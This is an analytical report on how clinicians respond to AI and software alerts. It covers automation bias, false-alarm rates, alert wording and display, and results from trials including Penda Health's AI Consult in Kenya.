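All of these participants were students or other volunteers new to the task. Professionals who can see the raw data may behave differently. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts warning working controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Although 45% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them later. Controllers often saw the problem themselves and changed an aircraft's course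 before the alert appeared.

A nurse standing next to a patient is in a similar position to those controllers, but a nurse who receives an agent's message about someone at home has much less information, and is closer to the participants in the first Berlin experiment unless the message includes the readings behind it. Checking may also take far longer than eight seconds. Sentinel spent nearly three minutes on the reading of 172/117, and a nurse who wanted to verify its rating would have to read much of the same record.

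### Automation bias

Participants in the second Berlin experiment made the right decision on 98% of alarms when a tenth were true, but on only 87% when nine-tenths were true. They checked the unreliable alarms but often acted on the reliable ones without checking them. This saved time, and accepting a small risk of error may have been reasonable, but it shows that people can stop catching a system's mistakes when it is reliable enough.

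Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. The concern is older than language models. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in radiology, where relying too heavily on software that marks suspicious areas on scans could make radiologists' readings worse.

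A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training protects doctors from this bias. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

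Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

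The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from being misled by bad advice. It had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone. In the three cases with errors, the comparison group got correct advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of that advice rather than the harm of the wrong advice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. If a real system were wrong less often, fewer patients would be exposed to errors, but doctors might check less and catch a smaller share of them.

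Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians in this trial had AI training and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each recommendation, this group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. The group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

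In Lee and See's terms, the benchmark figure helps a doctor set the right overall level of trust, and the traffic light helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones. The trial tested the two together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped in individual cases, since the benchmark figure was the same for sound and flawed recommendations. But if the three models shared a mistake, the traffic light could do harm by showing green next to a wrong answer.

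### When protocol turns an alert into an order

Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience, was helping in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of fluids immediately, according to the Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

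Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Scientific American tells the story from Hart's side, and the hospital would not comment, so it is uncertain how much harm the fluid would have done.

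The alert may well have been correct. Hart objected to the treatment, and nothing in the story rules out sepsis. If the woman had it, the alert would count as a warranted escalation in a study of the software, and a nurse with perfectly calibrated trust in the alert would have agreed that she needed urgent attention. But a large dose of fluid would still not be safe for someone whose kidneys cannot remove it. The software estimated a risk, and the hospital's protocol, written in advance for patients in general, tied a treatment to that estimate.

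We can't tell whether the charge nurse trusted the software, because she or he may have followed the protocol despite serious doubts. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they hold that trust matters less in organisations that run on fixed procedures. Where everyone must follow the protocol, a high compliance rate mostly measures obedience to it. If the model's PPV fell by half, the rate might hardly change, and managers who took it as a sign of confidence in the software would not learn of the problem from it.

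Beebe, the nurse who questioned BioButton, described a similar rule. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, she recalls a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the leukaemia into account. She could follow the alert without asking anyone, but she needed a physician's approval to override it. Some clinicians will follow alerts they don't believe when overriding them takes more effort.

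A reasonable argument for such rules is that sepsis can kill quickly, and staff left to their own judgment may start ignoring true alerts if many others are false. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. Their example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, whose instructions pilots normally have to follow. But the recommendation is for situations where operators have no other information to check an alarm against. Hart could check the alert because the patient was in front of him and her catheter was visible.

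A rule could instead require a nurse to examine the patient at once and let the treatment depend on what the nurse finds. That would protect against the cry-wolf effect without requiring treatment after every alert, but the examinations would still take time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Alerts therefore need a reasonable PPV even if the rule only requires an examination.

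### What clinicians say they need, and what they do

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents. The participants were fairly comfortable delegating scheduling, documentation and coordination, but were more worried about clinical tasks that involve uncertainty or judgment. One nurse would be glad to have an agent coordinate the next steps in a patient's care but would still want to know what it had done and changed. Others wanted to check an agent's entries themselves.

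Participants also expected to remain responsible for an agent's actions, which helps explain why they wanted to check its work. Several thought that checking would use up some of the time the agent saved them. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. In Meyer's terms, they were describing low reliance. An agent that handles 100 cases and escalates ten saves little work if a nurse feels obliged to look at the other 90.

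American nurses who spoke to Scientific American wanted carefully validated tools and alerts that came with an explanation. Beebe, a nurse, found BioButton's alerts vague because they reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and she often followed them up and found nothing. UC Davis Health dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Her distrust seems to have been well calibrated, and a campaign to make nurses more trusting would have been a mistake here.

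Statements like these help identify what is wrong with a system, but they are a poor guide to how people will behave. Mache and colleagues' participants were volunteers, mostly talking about agents they had not yet used. Someone who sincerely intends to check everything may stop when the ward gets busy, as some participants in Berlin did when they had a third task. Flawed advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had taken a course in evaluating AI output critically. Conversely, a nurse who says in a survey that she distrusts sepsis alerts may follow every one because her hospital requires it.

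Hospitals can measure behaviour more directly. To test compliance, they could include deliberately wrong escalations in a simulation, as Qazi and colleagues did with diagnoses. They could then count how many clinicians reject the wrong escalations and how many also reject correct ones. To test reliance, they could record how often staff check patients about whom the agent has raised no concern, and compare that with the number of missed escalations an audit finds among those patients. If staff rarely check these patients and the audit keeps finding some who needed help, staff are relying on the agent too much, whatever they say about trusting it.

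## What an escalation says and how it interrupts

Beebe complained that BioButton's alerts were vague. A clinician who receives an escalation needs to know what is wrong, how urgent it is and what to do next. A message can make one of these clear but not the others. For example, "Possible sepsis" doesn't indicate how urgent the problem is, and a clinician who reads "Urgent: review patient" still doesn't know what is wrong.

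Kim and colleagues contrast an uninformative alert, "BP > 140", with a message that the patient's systolic pressure (the upper figure) has swung by 50 points in 24 hours. If the message also includes the patient's usual range, a nurse can see that something has changed, even if she decides it can wait. Sentinel's makers argue this but did not test how anyone responded to either wording. Their results also show that a big swing can be a poor reason to call. Of the 105 readings that Sentinel rated higher than the clinicians' majority did, 25 involved large swings, and Sentinel sometimes escalated a normal reading, such as 121/75, because the patient's pressure had varied in the past. A message about a swing should therefore include the latest reading.

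A complete message about the 82-year-old woman with the reading of 172/117 might look like this. The clinical facts come from her case, but the time and instructions are invented.

> Emergency: phone this patient within 60 minutes. Her home reading at 9:10 today showed blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59. Her diastolic pressure is usually about 79, and her pulse averages 95 and was 111 four days ago. She is 82 and has heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease. She was in hospital two months ago for respiratory failure, and her medication list may be out of date. Ask about headache, confusion, chest pain, breathlessness and new medicines, and have her repeat the reading. If she has any of these symptoms or does not answer, call an ambulance. This is a single reading, and it is not known whether the cuff was on properly.

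A nurse can make the phone call after reading only the first line. Sentinel's reasoning about this patient was much longer, with numbered points, one of them headed "OMINOUS HEMODYNAMIC PATTERN", and a list of three possible causes, including raised pressure inside the skull. A physician might want all of that later.

Sentinel rates urgency on four severity levels and separately picks one of six actions, such as fixing equipment, educating the patient or requesting an urgent clinical review. This separation is sensible because a broken blood pressure cuff and heart failure may both need attention within a day, but from different people.

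The first draft of an alert often leaves the clinician unsure what to do. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* describes how a team tested an alert about strep throat on 12 clinicians in four rounds. All three participants in the first round said the guidance was unclear and they could not tell what to do next. The team added reasons and spelled out the options, but the next group found the alert too wordy, so the team shortened it. Between the first and last rounds, the share of participants who completed every task rose from two-thirds to 100%, and the average time fell from 86 to 65 seconds. The sample is too small for these figures to prove much, but the two complaints show how adding information to make an alert clearer can make it too wordy.

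An alert that asks for one specific action can change what clinicians do. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, an alert suggested adding a diagnosis that seemed to be missing from the patient's record. Clinicians added it in 22.1% of cases when they saw the alert and in 2.3% when the software logged the alert without showing it. The trial did not include a vaguer alert, so we don't know how much the specific request contributed.

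### Pop-ups and passive alerts

A message also has to get noticed. The clearest recent comparison of interruptive and passive alerts is *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), a study in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. When the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly assigned the visit to either a pop-up or a line in the side panel reading "elevated suicide risk score", which opened the same pop-up if the clinician hovered over it.

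| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Side panel only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

A year earlier, when the same clinics had neither alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of visits by similar patients. This comparison was not randomised, but it gives no sign that the passive alert helped.

The pop-up worked much better, but clinicians documented an assessment after only 63 of the 121 decisions to do one, compared with 11 of 12 with the passive alert. In the other 58 cases, some clinicians may have assessed the patient without writing it down, and some may have clicked the button to get rid of the pop-up. Counting clicks would have given almost twice as many assessments as clinicians documented.

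The trial can't show whether patients benefited, because the medical centre recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk or the centre's records missed attempts.

Studies in this field often lack evidence on patient outcomes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials, but ten of the 13 did not report what happened to patients. Studies with weaker designs, which compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked it over time, found improvements more often, in 50 of 56 cases.

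Interruptions are riskier in some settings than in others. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted anaesthetists to use less of the gases that warm the climate. According to *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*, the team chose a coloured alert at the side of the screen because they worried that a pop-up might appear during a serious emergency in the operating room. That was a good reason to accept a weaker response, since missing the alert would not harm the patient.

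A "remind me later" button may not save clinicians time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed a pop-up alert about helping patients stop smoking spent as long on it as those who completed it, partly because it came back. The researchers suggest a longer gap before an alert returns, or a limit of two or three appearances per visit. They did not recommend turning the pop-ups off, because clinicians responded to them much more than to passive alerts.

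### Severity tiers and tailoring by role

A tiered system interrupts clinicians only for the most serious problems and shows the rest passively. Sentinel escalated 144 of 467 readings. If only its "emergency" ratings interrupted someone, there would be 56 interruptions, and they would still cover 23 of the 24 readings that a majority of the clinicians called emergencies. The other 88 escalations could go on a list, as long as someone reads it the same day.

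It is less clear that tiers make clinicians more likely to follow alerts. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts, all from before AI agents. The most common variations on a plain pop-up were tiers, shortcuts for common corrections (such as a button that reduces the dose) and a requirement to give a reason for overriding. None of these appeared to raise acceptance, which the review defined as a change to the prescription. Only tailoring alerts by role appeared to, usually by sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

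For their main comparison, Hussain and colleagues used the 22 studies that had checked patients' records for changes. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups (15 studies) and 61.6% of advice that reached them in other ways (seven studies). The Vanderbilt trial compared pop-ups with a line of text that clinicians could easily miss, which may explain why pop-ups did far better than the alternative there. In four of Hussain's seven studies, the alternative was a pharmacist. Two more used fax or mail, and in the last one prescribers started the check themselves.

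Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups, take over work that suits their training and filter out irrelevant alerts. Filtering could account for the whole difference in acceptance. Suppose prescribers would accept 39 of 100 alerts, and a pharmacist discards 37 of those they would reject. The prescribers then accept 39 of the remaining 63, or 62%, without having become any more receptive. They still benefit from 37 fewer interruptions, but the pharmacist must read all 100 alerts. An agent that checks the record before calling anyone could do some of this filtering.

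The studies also covered different drugs and hospitals, so role tailoring may have looked better partly because the pharmacists handled alerts that were easier to accept. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on how they are measured. Three studies in the review both counted clicks in the pop-up and searched the record for later changes. The rates were 18%, 26% and 40% by clicks, and 47%, 41% and 66% by records. Counting clicks misses doctors who dismiss the alert and lower the dose an hour later, while searching the record includes changes that doctors would have made anyway.

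The review left out hard stops, which make an alert very slow or difficult to override. Hussain and colleagues note that these have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted alerts to interrupt them more or less depending on the danger and what else they were doing. They considered an alert successful if it changed a patient's care, whereas administrators in the same study considered it successful if it functioned as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations.

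Clinicians may dismiss a relevant alert if it appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One participant wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, which would replace repeated checking with one interruption.

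### What prescribers want an agent to show

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs how an AI agent should escalate to them. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Few wanted an agent to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and 5% or less for any new prescription.

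The survey described a mechanism that stops the agent and sends the case to a clinician when the agent's calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it." Some of them may not permit it with the mechanism either, because the answer is also true for people who oppose AI prescribing under any conditions, and the survey offered them no better one.

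Respondents also rated the safety of two agents on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as safe as an agent that never escalates. The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. Respondents apparently considered uncalibrated escalation less safe than none, perhaps because clinicians might rely on it.

LaRocco and colleagues described two escalations, one for each kind of uncertainty. In the first, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the second, the agent's training data included few patients like the one being treated.

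| What the escalation should show | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Other answers | 13.7% | 16.2% |

Prescribers wanted help choosing between reasonable drugs, but many did not want suggestions when the patient was unfamiliar to the system. Still, no option won a majority for the unfamiliar patient, and some respondents wrote that they wanted both. Using one display for every escalation would therefore disappoint many people.

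No single answer received a majority on who should set the escalation threshold, either. Regulators, independent clinical boards and multi-stakeholder bodies together received 59.5% of the answers, while the AI company received only 5.3%.

The last questions concerned blame for a patient's serious reaction to a new prescription issued by an agent. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5 in four versions of the scenario. On average, they held organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals in all four. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and escalated, and the clinician had agreed with it. If the agent had reported high confidence instead, the clinician's responsibility rating was 0.16 points lower. When the agent had not escalated, the AI company's rating was 0.29 points higher if the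 agent had been confident than if it had been unsure. Patients received the least blame in every version, even though they had consented to the use of AI.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the agent reports its confidence and lets them review the case. The difference of 0.16 points on a five-point scale is weak evidence for this, and the survey had no direct question about it. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also described what they would want from hypothetical escalations, and the display clinicians prefer may not lead to the best decisions.

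### Whether to show a recommendation

The main argument for including a recommendation is that it saves time. A physician who gets "renew for 90 days, pending a potassium test" can approve it in seconds, whereas Doctronic's escalated cases in Utah came without a proposed answer. But for a related task, replying to patients' messages, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts saved time inconsistently in real use, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending.

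The argument against recommendations is that they can anchor readers, who then adjust too little from the suggested answer or simply accept it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in pathology and found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse. If that holds, recommendations are riskiest for the busy clinicians who would save the most time by using them.

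Leaving the recommendation out has its own risk. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each needs its own treatment. The clinicians first decided on three cases without AI, then on six with an AI's prediction for each condition. For one group, the software replaced predictions likely to mislead them with the words "the model defers to you".

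The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld by mistake.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. They could also still see predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may also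 have affected the results.

These findings complicate the preference for clinical data alone when the patient is unfamiliar. An agent that withholds every suggestion might do less harm than one that answers two questions and leaves the third blank, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test that. The message could state the open question directly: "Heart failure not assessed. Please decide whether to treat it." Even this may not be enough, because participants had already ticked a box confirming that a deferral expressed no opinion.

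Listing competing options avoids pushing a single answer, but it can still anchor the reader to the listed drugs. LaRocco's survey found that prescribers like this format for ambiguous cases, but it doesn't show that they choose better with it.

### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations often make AI advice more persuasive without helping clinicians reject bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, only two of them in real clinical settings. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. One study also found that clinicians agreed more with advice worded as instructions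 than with neutral descriptions.

Explanations probably help most when the reader can check them. A nurse can look up whether a patient's pulse was 111 four days ago, but she can't check a claim that the overall pattern is ominous. In Jackson's review, explanations specific to the patient also did better than general accounts of how the model works.

Clinicians may not mind if the explanation is wrong. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. The researchers showed participants a correct warning that a patient would deteriorate, with two computer-generated explanations. The vital sign that had triggered the alarm came first in one explanation and was missing from the other. This disagreement did not greatly concern participants as long as the warning was accurate. That is reasonable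 if the explanation only has to get them to the bedside, but a nurse who uses it to decide what to check first could start with the wrong vital sign. Participants valued explanations more in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected to need them less as they got to know a system.

There is even less evidence on confidence figures. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the certainty shown was very high. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Confidence figures can only help if they are calibrated, and the psychiatric chatbots would have shown high confidence each time they missed an emergency.

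Asking clinicians which display they trust is not enough to decide which one to use. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants reported less trust in some versions of an AI tool than in the Centor score, a familiar checklist for strep throat, but were more likely to agree with the AI's advice.

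## Correct alerts that went unheeded: AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at a chain of Kenyan clinics, sorts its alerts by severity, gives a reason for each and suggests a specific action. In a randomised trial, independent doctors judged the advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of the tool's most serious alerts, but clinicians followed only a fifth of those alerts in full.

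The chain, Penda Health, is a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It built the tool on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but some clinicians said they clicked only for complex or unclear cases. Clinicians who are wrong but feel sure have little reason to click, so a button can't do much about their mistakes.

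For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool. Harmful advice was much rarer (115 visits), but clinicians adopted it at least partly in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for beneficial advice.

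Inertia may partly explain that last comparison. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan.

### Checking each step of a visit

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that runs without a request. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The record has fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time a clinician finishes typing in one of these and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick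 and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can then leave the plan unchanged.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old but did not mention the anaemia shown by a blood test. After a red alert flagged the omission, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record.

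Penda defined AI Consult's colours in the model's instructions and added examples of each. Red has no numerical threshold, so changing when it appeared meant rewriting the examples. Penda made missing vital signs an example of red, because a clinician can't sensibly choose tests or a diagnosis without them.

### What went wrong in testing

Penda first had the tool check the notes when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking the notes whenever the clinician left a field solved that problem but could cause a loop of alerts. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was still typing, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the field. The software then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could produce another red alert. Engineers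 stopped the loop by no longer counting that click as leaving the field.

The model also gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have drastically changed how Penda's clinicians worked, so the team made the threshold more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also gave alerts when a child's blood pressure was missing, although Penda does not routinely measure it in children.

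The absence of an alert also caused trouble in an early design, which had no green tick. Clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick, added later, showed them that the check had finished.

Penda's staff discovered one fault only by watching clinicians at work. So many clinicians were using the tool at once that replies had become much slower, and the advice could arrive after the decision. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Penda valued speed over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because even excellent advice is of little use once the patient has gone to collect the medicine.

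### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, where the model checked the notes and the software logged the alerts without showing them to clinicians. Clinicians fix some problems unprompted, for example by filling in a missing detail later in the visit. Penda could use shadow mode to measure how often this happens and avoid crediting the alerts with those corrections.

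Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was red at its last check. If a clinician corrects the problem, the software checks again and the colour will probably change. A high rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or chose not to act on them.

The rate started at 35–40% in both groups, and over the first month it was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored them because they did not realise how important the alerts were.

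In March, Penda began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic, called peer champions, coached clinicians weekly, and training sessions used real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had received the medicine, so coaches asked them to write during the visit. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the group without them.

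Some of that gap arose before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the first check of some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those without. Clinicians with alerts had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes. This also makes the 20% figure less impressive, because only about 35% of visits were starting red by then. The improvement also varied between clinicians. The rate for the clinician at the 10th percentile fell from 20% to zero, while the rate at the 90th percentile worsened again towards the end.

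We can't tell how much of the change came from coaching. Penda made the alerts faster and more reliable around the same time, and it did not randomly assign some clinicians to get alerts without coaching.

The rate also depends on the model's judgement, so clinicians could lower it by writing what the model checks for. Korom and colleagues therefore compared the final colours with the ratings of physicians who did not know about the tool.

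| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Red indicated a greater chance of error in diagnosis and treatment, but errors in tests were equally likely whatever the colour. A clinician would therefore have had little reason to heed a red alert about tests. A third of the treatment plans left in green also contained an error, so the tick was weak reassurance.

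### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without. Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without alerts and 29% with them, and treatment errors in 57% and 49%.

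In the first month, when clinicians left most red alerts unresolved, treatment errors were only 4% lower, and the difference could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that the tool helps only if clinicians act on it, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and errors in the choice of tests fell slightly more in the first month than later.

OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors work for OpenAI and others for Penda. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, which protects against the most obvious bias, but they saw only the written record. Clinicians with alerts wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better documentation. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than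 chance on whether it contained an error.

The alerts did not clearly benefit patients. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the group with alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the phone.

### Safety reports and two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had alerts and five about the others. Penda's reviewers concluded that the tool's advice might have prevented or reduced harm in six cases, three in each group, if the clinician had seen and followed it. Two of the six patients died.

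One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the shadow-mode group and could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access to the alerts, which recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when the software did not display red alerts reliably or record whether clinicians acknowledged them.

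So neither death is a proven case of a clinician ignoring a correct alert. Nearly half of all visits started with a red alert, so a red alert in the record of a patient who later died is weak evidence by itself. But these alerts were specific to what was wrong with the patients, and the reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable. The first death also shows a drawback of shadow mode, which can record an urgent warning while the patient is still in the clinic without showing it to anyone.

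In three other cases in the group with alerts, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began four days after the first study ended and was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

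Researchers phoned patients after three and 14 days to check for treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

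The adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw rate was slightly higher with it, probably because the groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

Clinicians with the tool again wrote better records. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI Consult group. But the researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or whether adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment.

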